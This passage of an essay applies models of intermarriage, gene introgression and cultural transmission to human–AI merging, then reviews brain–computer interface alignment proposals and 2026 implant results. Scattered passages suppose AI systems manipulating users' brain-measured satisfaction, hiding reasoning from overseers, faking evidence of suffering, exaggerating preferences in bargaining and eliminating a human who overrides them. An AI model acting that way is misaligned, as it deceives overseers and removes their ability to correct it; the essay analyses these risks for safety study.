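When F is one half, the trait takes until the 31st generation to reach a majority, and when F is 1, it never spreads. Endogamy therefore protects a group whose trait tends not to be passed on in mixed homes, but it limits the spread of a trait that tends to be passed on. Conquerors who forbid mixed marriage may give up their best chance of converting the population peacefully.

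A modest bias can therefore outweigh a large difference in numbers, which is encouraging for anyone who expects humans to be the smaller part of a merger. But this takes sixteen generations, or about four hundred years. The Norse of Normandy lost their language in about four generations, and a b of 0.4 would only have cut the 5% to about 2% in that time. Either mixed couples there passed on Norse much less often than a b of 0.4 implies, or children were also learning French outside the home. With the most extreme bias, where mixed couples never pass on the minority's trait, random marriage cuts 5% to one person in 400 in a single generation.

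The formula takes b as given. It also needs a separate b for each trait, because a couple may favour the mother's side in one matter and the father's in another. The online tutorial *Model 6*, which works through the Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman models, cites a survey of Stanford students from the early 1980s in which students' religious denomination followed their mothers' more strongly and their political orientation followed their fathers'. This makes Paraguay's combination of a Guaraní language and a Spanish religion less odd.

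Children also learn from people who are not their parents. In the tutorial's extended model, the children first take a trait from their parents and then look at n members of their own generation. Anyone who still has B, and who sees at least one person with A, switches with probability s. If p' is the share with A after the parents have had their say, the share after the peers have had theirs is

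p'' = p' + (1 − p')s[1 − (1 − p')ⁿ]

The tutorial includes a run in which parents tend to reduce A and peers spread it. Only 1% of people have A at the start, mixed couples pass it on 40% of the time, and a tenth of marriages are endogamous. With family transmission alone, A would vanish. But each child also sees five peers and, if any of them has A, has a one in ten chance of switching to it. The trait rises to about 60% of the population and stays there. If mixed couples passed it on more than about 44% of the time, with everything else the same, everyone would end up with A.

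The assumptions in that run favour A, because nobody who has it can be persuaded to give it up. Still, the run shows how influences outside the home can outweigh a bias within it, as the markets and schools of Chinese cities outweighed the influence of Manchu parents. Learning from peers also doesn't require having children, so this half of the model is easier to apply to people and AI.

### Genes flow into the invader

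Each parent supplies half of a child's chromosomes, so b is fixed at one half for most genes, and mixed couples can't favour one side's genes the way they can favour one side's language. Yet interbreeding after an invasion is very lopsided and usually favours the locals.

Currat, Ruedi and colleagues (2008), in *The Hidden Side of Invasions*, simulated a species spreading into territory that a related species already occupied. They were studying introgression, the lasting entry of genes from one population into another through interbreeding. Their world was a grid of 10,000 locations, all full of locals at the start, and the invader entered near one corner. At each location, the rate of successful interbreeding in a generation was

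γ × 2N₁N₂ / (N₁ + N₂)²

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species there and γ measures how easily they interbreed. A γ of 0 means that they never do, and a γ of 1 means that they mate at random. Each species then passes genes to the other in proportion to its own numbers.

Suppose five invaders arrive among fifty locals and γ is 3%. The formula then gives a rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, the locals contribute a quarter of a gene copy (0.5% of fifty), which is about 5% of the invaders' pool, and the invaders contribute a fortieth of a copy (0.5% of five), which is about 0.05% of the locals' pool. The same matings therefore change the invaders a hundred times as much as the locals.

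Population growth then amplifies the difference. The invaders are few and have room to multiply, so a local gene that enters their population early is copied many times. An invader's gene that enters the local population doesn't get the same boost, because that population is already full or shrinking. The descendants of these mixed invaders settle the next location and interbreed with the locals there, so the invading population carries a larger share of local genes the further it spreads.

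In several of the simulations, the invaders drove the local species to extinction, yet a γ of 3% was enough for local genes to make up as much as 95% of the invaders' neutral genes, which are genes that neither help nor harm their carriers. The territory in these runs could support two or ten times as many invaders as locals. When the invaders outnumbered the locals by a hundred to one, local genes completely replaced the invaders' neutral genes only if γ was above 10%. A shorter invasion of a smaller area needed about four times as much interbreeding for the same effect.

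Migration among the invaders reduced introgression. When many of them moved between neighbouring locations, their own genes kept reaching the front and competing with the local genes there. A steady supply of people from home seems to have protected conquerors' languages in much the same way.

Currat and colleagues then checked the prediction against published studies of animals and plants. They looked mainly at DNA from mitochondria and chloroplasts, small structures inside cells that have their own genes, usually inherited from one parent. In 44 cases, it was clear which species had arrived second. Genes had passed from the local species into the invader in 36 of them, and in most cases the local species' version of this DNA had almost entirely replaced the invader's. Iberian hares, for example, carry mitochondrial DNA from mountain hares. Genes passed the other way in seven cases, and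 in one the direction varied by region.

This is good support, though published cases are not a random sample of invasions. The team also had to leave out many cases because nobody knew which species had come first. The team suggests several reasons for the exceptions. Natural selection may favour an invader's gene. One species may prefer the other's mates, one sex may move around more, or hybrids of one sex may die more often. The asymmetry also does not appear when interbreeding is so rare that none happens at the invasion front while the invaders are still few.

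Modern humans and Neanderthals show how much depends on γ. *The Spatial Signature of Introgression After a Biological Invasion With Hybridization* (2020), which extends the same model, treats modern humans as the invaders of Neanderthal Eurasia. People outside sub-Saharan Africa today get about 2% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. Even weak interbreeding can swamp an invader with local genes, so such a small share from the locals implies strong barriers to interbreeding.

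Anyone who hopes that human values will enter an AI as local genes enter an invader faces a larger problem. The 95% applies to neutral genes. Genes that give the invader its distinctive form or behaviour resist replacement, so an invader could take nearly all its genes from the locals and still behave like an invader. Currat and colleagues propose finding these genes by looking for stretches of DNA that stayed the invader's own when everything around them became local. Values are not neutral either, because they affect what their holder does.

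### The father-tongue hypothesis

Among humans, language has often gone the opposite way from ancestry. In *Mother tongue and Y chromosomes*, a short 2011 article in *Science*, the geneticist Peter Forster and the archaeologist Colin Renfrew examined what happens to language when newcomers settle among an existing population. They compared Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, with mitochondrial DNA, which children get from their mothers. They wrote that a change of language "may require a minimum proportion of immigrant males". Mitochondrial DNA reflected older settlement and did not predict which language had survived.

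Their most striking example was New Guinea. Seafaring peoples from the west had settled parts of the coast, and pockets of their languages now alternate with areas where people speak older ones. According to the University of Cambridge, where both men worked, the newcomers' maternal lines make up 40–50% in both kinds of area, but their paternal lines are common mainly where people speak the newcomers' languages. The university calls these languages Polynesian, but the linguistics blog Languages of the World pointed out in *Mother tongue comes from your (prehistoric) father, or does it?* (2011) that the wider family is Austronesian. The blog adds figures for Iceland, where about 75% of paternal lines but only about 30% of maternal lines are Scandinavian. Many of the mothers came from Ireland, but Icelandic is a Scandinavian language.

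Forster and Renfrew suggested that pioneering groups had more men than women, that the men married local women, and that the father's language often dominated in the family. Mothers would then have taught their children the father's language. *Munda languages are father tongues, but Japanese and Korean are not* infers that this must have been a common pattern in prehistory, though its title names Japanese and Korean as exceptions.

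The geneticist and blogger Razib Khan found the idea plausible but noted that Forster and Renfrew wrote that "a correlation is emerging" without ever calculating one. In *The words of the father* (Khan, 2011), he also argued that looking at families misses the larger groups involved. In Latin America, Spanish men arrived in organised groups and destroyed the local male elite. Khan inferred from the New Guinea data that where Papuan languages survived, local men had stayed in charge. On this reading, the outcome depends on which group of men held power, and the fathers' chromosomes are mostly a marker of that.

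In *Reconciling the father tongue and mother tongue hypotheses in Indo-European populations*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2018) measured how much each pair of 34 Indo-European-speaking populations differed in paternal lines, maternal lines, vocabulary and speech sounds. Neighbours tend to resemble each other in all four, so the team removed the effect of geographic distance. Two correlations remained, one between differences in vocabulary and differences in paternal lines (0.20), and the other between differences in speech sounds and differences in maternal lines (0.43).

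To explain the pattern, Zhang and colleagues suggest that local women learned their husbands' words but kept their own accent, and that the children picked up both. This may be true, but correlations between whole populations can't show what happened in households, and the link with fathers is weak. All 34 populations also belong to one language family, whose spread might have produced the pattern.

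Other societies work differently. Vanderbilt University's *Genes + culture* (2024) describes research by Yakov Pichkar, Alexandra Surowiec and Nicole Creanza showing that whether languages pass down through mothers depends on custom, including whether a society traces descent through women or men. Fogarty and colleagues summarise the research as showing that language tends to match maternal DNA where couples settle with the wife's people. Khan's point about power and this finding about residence both suggest that the parent's sex matters less than whose community surrounds the child.

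The side that loses its language can still influence the winner's. In 2025 Scientific American reported on a team that used genetic data to find 126 cases where two distinct populations had interbred. When the two had spoken unrelated languages, those languages became 4 to 9 percent more likely to share features. This effect is small compared with the replacement of a whole language.

Genes and culture can therefore move in opposite directions during the same conquest. When a few armed men marry local women, their descendants' ancestry becomes more local with each generation of further mixing, because b for genes is one half and the locals are numerous. The men's language still spreads, because its status pushes b for language well above one half. Antioquia, with its Spanish fathers, Indigenous mothers and Spanish speech, is a very clear example. Ancestry is thus a poor guide to whose values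 prevailed. Similarly, a human–AI system could contain a great deal of human material, such as human text and human brains, but that would not settle what the system aims at.

### Parents who choose and invest

So far b has been a fixed number, which leaves out parents' preferences about how their children turn out. In *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier included those preferences to explain why ethnic and religious minorities in the United States had not blended into the majority, although social scientists before the 1960s had expected them to.

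In their model, parents who share a trait can try to teach it to their child, and they succeed with probability τ. If they fail, the child copies somebody at random from the whole population. When a share q of people have the trait, a couple who both have it will raise a child with it with probability

τ + (1 − τ)q

Without any effort, a family in a 95% majority raises a child like itself 95% of the time, while a family in a 5% minority does so 5% of the time. The minority family has to increase its effort, τ, to about 0.8 to reach 81%. Minority parents therefore have more reason to spend time and money on this, and to worry about it.

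Mixed couples in this model cannot teach either trait, so their children copy someone at random, and b in the earlier formula equals the trait's share of the population. A minority trait can shrink quickly as a result. Suppose that people marry at random and that every couple who share a trait, in the majority or the minority, pass it on. A trait held by 5% of people would then fall to about 0.7% in one generation. If majority couples made no effort, some of their children would copy the minority, and the share would stay at about 5%. Bisin and Verdier call their assumption about mixed couples extreme and say they need only the weaker assumption that such couples are less effective at passing on a trait. They cite studies in which children of mixed religious marriages had weaker religious commitments. In an Australian study, the advantage of same-faith parents vanished once the researchers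 accounted for how much the parents discussed religion, which suggests that the advantage came from the parents' effort.

So people who care about their children's traits have a reason to care whom they marry. In the model, they can put resources into entering a restricted pool where everyone shares their trait, and minorities put in more. French aristocrats have such a pool in the Rallye, a series of dances that the families of young single women take turns hosting, often in palaces. Orthodox Jews in the Boro Park neighbourhood of Brooklyn had matchmakers, who told each family how strictly the other kept religious rules. As love matches became more common there, some couples met at kosher pizza parlours and summer camps instead.

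Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, worked out where this leads, using a simpler model with one parent per child. The share q of trait A changes at the rate

q(1 − q)[d(A) − d(B)]

where d(A) and d(B) are the chances that parents of each kind succeed in teaching their trait directly. If parents relax as their trait becomes more common, and stop trying altogether once everybody shares it, a small enough minority will try harder than the majority, and the population settles at a stable mixture. Neither side absorbs the other.

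In a simple case, the burden of teaching on parents rises with the square of their effort. Each group's effort is then proportional to the other group's share of the population, multiplied by how much its own parents mind having a child of the other kind. If A parents mind three times as much as B parents, the stable mixture is three quarters A, whether A started with 1% or 99% of the population.

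The parents in this model have what Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. They want the best for their children but judge it by their own preferences. A devout mother would count it as a loss if her son became an atheist, even a contented one. The model depends on this partiality, because parents who cared only about the child's contentment would have no reason to prefer their own trait. Likewise, someone who knew a minority's customs but did not care whether they continued would put no effort into passing them on.

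There is some evidence that real parents behave like this. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, fitted a model of this kind to survey data. They found that the rates of intermarriage and religious upbringing were consistent with Protestants, Catholics and Jews all strongly preferring children of their own faith. In the 1960s, forecasters who extended recent trends in a straight line wrongly predicted that Orthodox Jews would assimilate. A model in which a group tries harder to pass on its faith as it shrinks would explain this mistake, but it doesn't prove that this is why the forecast failed.

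Hiller, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Marital Preferences and Stable Matching in Cultural Evolution*, model the marriage market in more detail and find that extra effort by small groups to pass on their culture is neither sufficient nor necessary for diversity to last. Whether a population becomes a melting pot depends on whom people want to marry and how couples form.

A more basic difficulty in applying Bisin and Verdier's model to conquest is that it covers only traits that don't affect a person's economic opportunities. They name language as a trait that does, and under a conqueror, religion often does too. Parents in a conquered city who want their daughter to marry well or their son to become an official may teach them the conquerors' ways, so that their effort speeds up absorption instead of resisting it.

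## How a human partner could change an AI's values

Intermarriage changes peoples through their children, who start without a language or a religion and can acquire them from both sides. A person who merges with an AI produces no such child, and both partners already have their own habits and aims when they meet.

Human values would therefore have to get into an AI some other way, either into the partner AI or into a later one that developers train with the human partner's help. Someone would have to decide what that AI learns from and what the learning changes.

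Whole-brain emulation, a proposed technique for running a copy of a person's brain on a computer, would at least create a new individual with human values. But the copy's only parent would be human, so it would be more like a clone than the child of a mixed marriage.

### An underspecified proposal

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger niplav looked for an explanation of how merging would make an AI safer but found none. niplav called the idea "underspecified" and worried that a whole company, Neuralink, was based on it. Most proposals seemed to amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers or inspect its workings, and an implant would let them do so faster. If the implant doubled the speed at which a person could supervise an AI, an AI that became twice as fast would cancel the gain.

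niplav repeats an earlier three-way division of what brain interfaces might do for AI safety: enhance human intelligence, merge people with AI, or aid alignment by giving developers better information about human values. niplav then divides merging itself by what the human contributes, which could be values, thinking or policies (an agent's rules for choosing its actions). A related proposal has the human approve the AI's reasoning. These are a critic's reconstructions of what merging might mean, since no advocate had spelled it out.

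Fuller accounts have appeared since. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting at which 16 researchers sorted possible approaches into six groups, including emulation, brain signals as reward, and "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking. The researchers judged that the approaches likely to help alignment most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The organisers ranked the costs themselves because nobody joined the group assigned to do it. The rankings record what the participants expected and are not much evidence of anything else.

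More recent work has concentrated on the human side. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models implants, lab-grown brain tissue and a combination of the two as ways for people to keep pace with AI. It compares their processing capacity with their risks to identity and consent, and notes that few detailed models consider the limits of augmentation from an alignment standpoint. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, argues that alignment research should study the person and the AI as one system. It calls for designers to specify boundaries, oversight and measurable effects on people's thinking, so that people keep their own judgement. That goal is worthwhile, but designers could achieve it without the AI's own aims ever changing. niplav's complaint still seems mostly right, because there is still little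 detail on how a person's values would become the AI's aims.

### Changing aims, informing and constraining

A useful test of any proposed way for a human partner to change an AI's values is to imagine removing the person. If the AI's aims had changed, it would keep acting on human values. If it had only learned what the person wanted, it would still know this, as a governor knows the customs of his province, but might have no reason to care. If the person had only been restraining the AI, it would be free to do as it liked.

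| Route | What the person supplies | What changes in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signals as reward | Reactions to its actions | Its parameters, and possibly its aims |
| Brain recordings as training data | Examples of human thinking | Its parameters, mainly its knowledge and skill so far |
| Brain signals during use | A yes or no to each output | Nothing lasting |
| Approval of its reasoning | A veto on lines of thought | Nothing lasting, unless developers also train it on the verdicts |
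| Long-term planning | Plans | The tasks it works on |
| Override | A different action | That action only |
| Tuning to one person | Writing, choices and corrections | Its notes on the person, or the parameters of one copy |
| Joint objective | Preferences and bargaining power | The goal that the pair pursue |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A lasting change in the model itself requires changing them, but that doesn't guarantee its aims will change. Similarly, a waiter who gets bigger tips for friendliness may become fond of his customers, or he may only learn to smile at the ones who tip.

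### Brain signals as reward and as data

In what niplav calls the input of values, an AI shows a person possible outcomes, the person signals how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the highest-rated ones. Researchers have tried a simple, related method with robots, using reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its parameters to collect more reward.

Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The reward came partly from error-related potentials, electrical responses the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. A decoder estimated the probability p that a stretch of brain recording contained such a response, and the arm received 1 − p on top of its task rewards. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with a detailed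 hand-designed reward succeeded in 54%, and one that received only rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions never succeeded.

So even a noisy brain signal can teach a robot something. But the twelve people in the study had never watched this arm. Kim replayed recordings from an earlier experiment in which they had watched a different robot make mistakes, so presumably the simulation's own standard determined when to play an "error" recording. Kim also scored the trained arms partly on how closely they followed a path chosen in advance. The experiment therefore could not show whether the robot had learned a preference peculiar to one of the twelve people.

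Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They used recordings of blood oxygen in the front of the brain from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot as it moved a block. Adding the decoded signal to the robot's reward had almost no effect. The signal did help when they used it to adjust the robot's estimates of how good each action was, or to choose which past attempts the robot should learn from most. This benefit appeared only early in training and was gone once the robot was succeeding in much more than a fifth of its attempts.

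Santaniello and colleagues trained their decoder to predict how close each of the robot's actions was to the best one, as measured by a nearly optimal control program. They acknowledge that this measure may not match what the participants thought of the action. In effect, they used brain signals as a noisy measure of a standard they already had. Transmitting human values instead requires a signal for things that people care about but nobody has managed to write down.

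A better signal would create another problem, because an AI rewarded for readings of satisfaction could learn to manipulate them. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that a model connected to the brain might nudge its user's moods or choices to improve its score. If the model could alter brain activity as well as read it, it might make the person feel satisfied without doing anything useful. Some participants in the 2023 workshop suggested measuring the well-being of all humanity through brain interfaces and using that as the reward, which would give an AI the same incentive on a much larger scale.

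Brain recordings can also serve as training data. According to the workshop's write-up, text and images are only products of human thought and capture a small part of what people intend and value. A model trained on recordings of the thinking itself might learn more of what text and images leave out.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, ran the most direct test of this idea covered here. They took brain scans of people judging how wrong various actions were and used them to train four small language models, alone or together with written moral questions. After 450 training runs, the scans had not consistently improved the models' answers compared with training on the questions alone. Nor had they made the models' internal activity significantly more like the brain's. The models were small and already old at the time, and there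 was little data, so a larger attempt might succeed.

Brain data have had more success with language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models tuned to resemble brain activity more closely did better on tests of linguistic competence. That is an improvement in skill, and it doesn't show that their aims changed. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill*, Bain, McCay and Singh (2026) discuss a broader possibility they call the "neural democratisation of AI", in which widespread neurotechnology yields more data and then better models of the brain that AI researchers could use. This too might make AI work in a more humanlike way without determining its aims.

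An AI can also use a brain signal without learning from it. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people's brain activity through the scalp while they looked at AI-generated images. Their best decoder was about 81% accurate at detecting whether a person was satisfied. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image generator made a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%.

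Some of that improvement probably came from having more attempts. The larger limitation for a merger is that the person contributed only a yes or a no, and the language model worked out what was wrong and how to fix it. The procedure did not change either model's parameters, so the next user would get the same system.

### Approving, planning and overriding

A human partner could also supervise the AI's thinking. niplav considers an AI that acts only in ways its overseer approves of, while the overseer follows its reasoning in real time through a brain interface. The overseer might catch a bad plan before the AI acted on it, or notice that the AI was hiding one line of thought inside another. By itself, this supervision constrains the AI without changing its values. If developers also trained the AI on the overseer's judgements, its aims might change, but it might instead learn to have bad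 thoughts in a form the overseer would not recognise.

The overseer's attention is the main limit. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that people have limited cognitive capacity and that researchers have paid too little attention to how people can give AI good feedback. niplav adds that inspecting an AI exposes the inspector to its influence. An AI that understood human psychology and the inspection tools could arrange its parameters so that the tools displayed something manipulative, such as apparent evidence that it was suffering from its confinement.

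Another option is to give the human the part of the work where bad aims would do the most damage. In niplav's example, this is long-term planning. The AI would plan only a few steps ahead, and a person with a brain interface would decide where those steps should lead. People could also predict how other people will behave, so the AI would never have to become good at it.

This arrangement somewhat resembles the Northern Wei's dependence on Chinese officials, and it gives the human a good deal of power while it lasts. However, the AI's aims could stay the same, and they would matter again if it found a way to plan for itself. An AI trained as a single network may also have no separate planning part to remove. And a human planner who depends on the AI for information about the world can make only the plans that this information supports.

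An override lets the human replace the AI's chosen action with another without having to plan anything. This is useful if the person notices the problem in time. But it does not change the AI's aims, so an AI that disagreed with the corrections would have a reason to get rid of the person who made them.

### A model tuned to one person

Tuning needs no implant, and it is the route most like a long marriage. Developers can let a model keep and consult notes on its user, which gives it information about the person. They can also adjust its parameters using the person's writing, choices and corrections, which might change what it tends to aim at. Over several years, the second method could teach an AI the person's standards in detail, including many the person had never put into words.

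People don't always reward what they value, though. The model may learn to flatter someone who enjoys flattery, or pick up their habit of losing their temper with people who disagree with them. It may also imitate them well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. For this reason, niplav trusts imitations less than emulations, which would copy the workings that produced the behaviour. People also change, so a faithful copy of someone's preferences at thirty could be a poor guide to what they want at fifty.

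Even successful tuning changes only one copy of the model. The next version usually starts from the developer's training, not from one customer's corrections, so a person who has changed an AI's values might lose that change when the company replaces the model. New releases could therefore help preserve the developer's values, much as steady arrivals from home helped conquerors keep their language.

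### A negotiated joint objective

The two sides might also keep their differences and agree on a compromise. *Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes three ways of aligning an AI with people: they force it to share their values, it discovers the same moral values by itself, or it accepts a social contract because the contract benefits both sides. The simplest way to write down such a contract is as a joint objective,

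wU(human) + (1 − w)U(AI)

where U(human) scores an outcome by the human's values, U(AI) scores it by the AI's, and w is the weight on the human's score, between 0 and 1. Suppose that the two have to decide whether to keep a valley as farmland or fill it with data centres.

| Option | Human's score | AI's score | Joint score if w = 0.5 | Joint score if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
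| Data centres | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The human prefers keeping the valley as farmland by 6 points, and the AI prefers building data centres there by 4. If the human's weight is w and the AI's is 1 − w, farmland wins when 6w is greater than 4(1 − w), which means when w is above 0.4. With equal weights they keep the farmland, and with a weight of 0.3 on the human they build the data centres, although neither has changed its mind. Any weight below 0.4 leads to the same decision as a weight of 0. A 30% weight therefore does not mean the human gets 30% of what they want, though a human with a small weight would still get their way on matters about which the AI was nearly indifferent.

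The weight also means nothing until the two sides agree on a unit. If the AI reported its scores as 20 and 60 instead of 2 and 6, its order of preference would be the same, but at w = 0.5 the data centres would win 32 to 15. Either side can therefore gain by exaggerating how much it cares, and a human would find it hard to check an AI's report.

Bargaining power comes largely from what each side could get without an agreement. In the standard model, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. If both would get 0 without a deal, and they can't compromise, they choose the data centres, because 4 × 6 = 24 is more than 10 × 2 = 20. If the human could get 2 points without a deal, the human's gains would be 8 from farmland and 2 from data centres, while the AI's would still be 2 and 6. They would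 then choose farmland, because 8 × 2 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12. A person who could live tolerably well without the AI would thus get a better bargain from it, but merging might well make living without it impossible.

Kim's robot had a weight of this sort on the brain signal. Kim set it at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and the arm did best at 0.7. The robot had no aims of its own and nothing to bargain with, so its designer could choose the weight. A company that owned the AI half of a merger might also be able to choose the weight, and set it to suit the company.

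If engineers built a new system with the mixture as its own aim, it would be more like a child of both sides than anything the other routes produce. If the AI kept U(AI) and only agreed to act on the mixture, the arrangement would be a treaty, and the AI could seek new terms when its prospects without the treaty improved. *Against Coercion* favours looking beyond control but concedes that alignment is far more difficult without control and requires very specific conditions.

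### Whether a brain holds values that a machine could read

The joint objective assumes that U(human) exists, and some of the brain-signal proposals assume that a device could find it. niplav doubts this, because a brain may not store what a person ultimately wants separately from their habits and their means of getting it.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain usually doesn't choose by giving each option a value on a single scale, a "common currency", and picking the highest, though many neuroscientists think it does. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can produce that order. They also value the same goods differently depending on how they are asked, and drawing their attention to an option can make them prefer it. Many brain signals do rise and fall with value, but the same signals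 might reflect attention or readiness to act. Hayden and Niv propose that people often learn directly what to do, and work out a preference only when asked.

Sripada (2026) defends the common currency in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He points out that activity in certain brain regions increases with the expected value of things as different as food, money and moral outcomes, and that this activity predicts how people will trade them off. He also argues that even direct learning needs a measure of value. A learner that strengthens successful actions has to add up its rewards to determine which ones succeeded, even if it never uses the total to choose an action. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review from August 2026, still lists as unresolved whether choices always require an integrated value.

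Sripada's answer would not help an implant much in cases where value shapes behavior during learning rather than at the moment of choice. A device that recorded an adult brain as it chose might find only habits formed by years of reward. Even a perfect reading of the common currency would show only how much someone wanted something at that moment. It would have accurately recorded Altman's craving for the internet but might have missed his disapproval of it entirely.

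Reading the underlying goals from brain activity is harder still. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer, describes human rewards as having many components that change over a lifetime and weaken as people satisfy them. It also reports that a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well. A good match with brain activity therefore can't reveal the brain's own objective. For vision models, the best scores for similarity to the brain had barely changed in six years.

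This objection is strongest against plans to extract values from the brain. Learning from a person's overrides and approval requires only their reactions, however the brain produces them. Children also learn values from their parents without reading their brains. The same survey describes how a young songbird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when an attempt sounds better than expected and fall quiet when it sounds worse. The bird has learned the tutor's standard by listening and now judges its own singing by it.

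The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose proposal the survey summarises, proposes trying to give an AI the circuits it would need for this kind of learning. He thinks that the adult brain is too complicated to copy values from, and that researchers should study the inborn circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, from which human motives develop. They would then build edited versions of the circuits behind social and moral feeling into an AI, which would learn the rest from experience. The survey also makes a related proposal, "AI domestication", in which AI systems would be raised through stages modelled on evolution, and cooperation would be one of the later stages. It gives the example of dogs, which could learn to live with people partly because both species are social mammals with similar circuits for social behaviour and emotion.

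Such an AI would be the closest equivalent to the missing child, since it would start without formed values and acquire them in human company. But neuroscientists understand the drives behind affection and parental care much less well than those behind hunger, so nobody yet knows what to build. The AI would also have to be designed this way from the beginning, so it would not help a person who had already merged with another system.

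## What brain–computer interfaces carry between person and AI

The case for an implant depends on what it could carry that a keyboard can't. As of late 2026, the implants people use at home carry intended movements and words from the brain to a computer. Other devices send signals the other way, mostly to treat a disease or restore a lost sense. If a person's values reach an AI through any of these devices, they do so through words and choices, as they would with a keyboard.

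### From neurons to a computer action

Neuralink's device reads signals from the brain. Vance describes how a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and each electrode picks up spikes from the cells beside it. By Neuralink's figures, 1,024 electrodes sampled 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits a sample, produce about 200 million bits per second. The wireless link can send only about one million bits per second, so the implant discards most of the recording before transmitting.

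A decoder then turns the spikes into a command. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. If r₁ to rₙ are the firing rates at n electrodes, the cursor's horizontal speed is

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and a second set of weights gives its vertical speed. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to imagine following a target around the screen, and pick the weights that best reproduce the target's motion. They have to repeat this from time to time, because the electrodes shift and the neurons change their behaviour. Modern decoders are more elaborate, but they do the same job.

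The effect of each imagined movement is a matter of convention. HardverFokusz.hu's *Agyával irányítja a GTA VI-ot a Neuralink tesztelője* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a Neuralink tester playing *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Engineers had matched the tester's imagined movements to the buttons and sticks of a game controller. Imagining moving the ring finger pressed the square button, and imagining pushing the right hand forward raised the nose of an aeroplane. The implant detected the imagined hand movement, not the tester's wish to fly.

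Speech implants record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat. A decoder estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model usually helps turn them into likely words. The system also has to distinguish words the person is trying to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a decoded brain state becomes the person's own expression only once they have selected and confirmed it. If someone prepares a sharp reply and then decides against it, an implant that sent the reply anyway would misrepresent them, even though it had decoded their brain activity correctly.

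### The devices in late 2026

Neuralink had put implants in 21 people by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and in more than 30 by November. On 25 November, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its LINK trial, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to provide the evidence for selling a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or for how long. People with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The implant is still experimental, and a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

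Neuralink's first two implants worked with far fewer electrodes than the surgeons put in. In the second participant, 39% worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*, and Musk put the figure for the first, Noland Arbaugh, at 10–15%. Both men could still control a computer. In early 2025, the first three participants used their implants independently for an average of 6.5 hours a day, according to a company figure in The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy*.

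On 28 October 2026, Neuralink released early data from VOICE, its speech project. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, and the decoder, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got about one word in 17 wrong. The study will have about six participants, and its main measure is safety, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Neuralink has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether it gave the participant the sentences in advance.

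Neuralink was not the first to develop a speech implant. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (roughly, "Musk, who lets ALS patients speak, is not yet number one"), 江流川 (2026) compares the company with university teams. In 2023, a team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute but got nearly a quarter of the words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute.

The longest record of home use comes from Casey Harrell, a participant at the University of California, Davis, who has ALS. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice Again* (Cassella, 2026) reports that he used his implant for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences. That is about six and a half hours a day, but only about 47 sentences an hour. He presumably spent much of the remaining time listening, thinking and using the computer, and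 a faster decoder would not shorten any of those activities.

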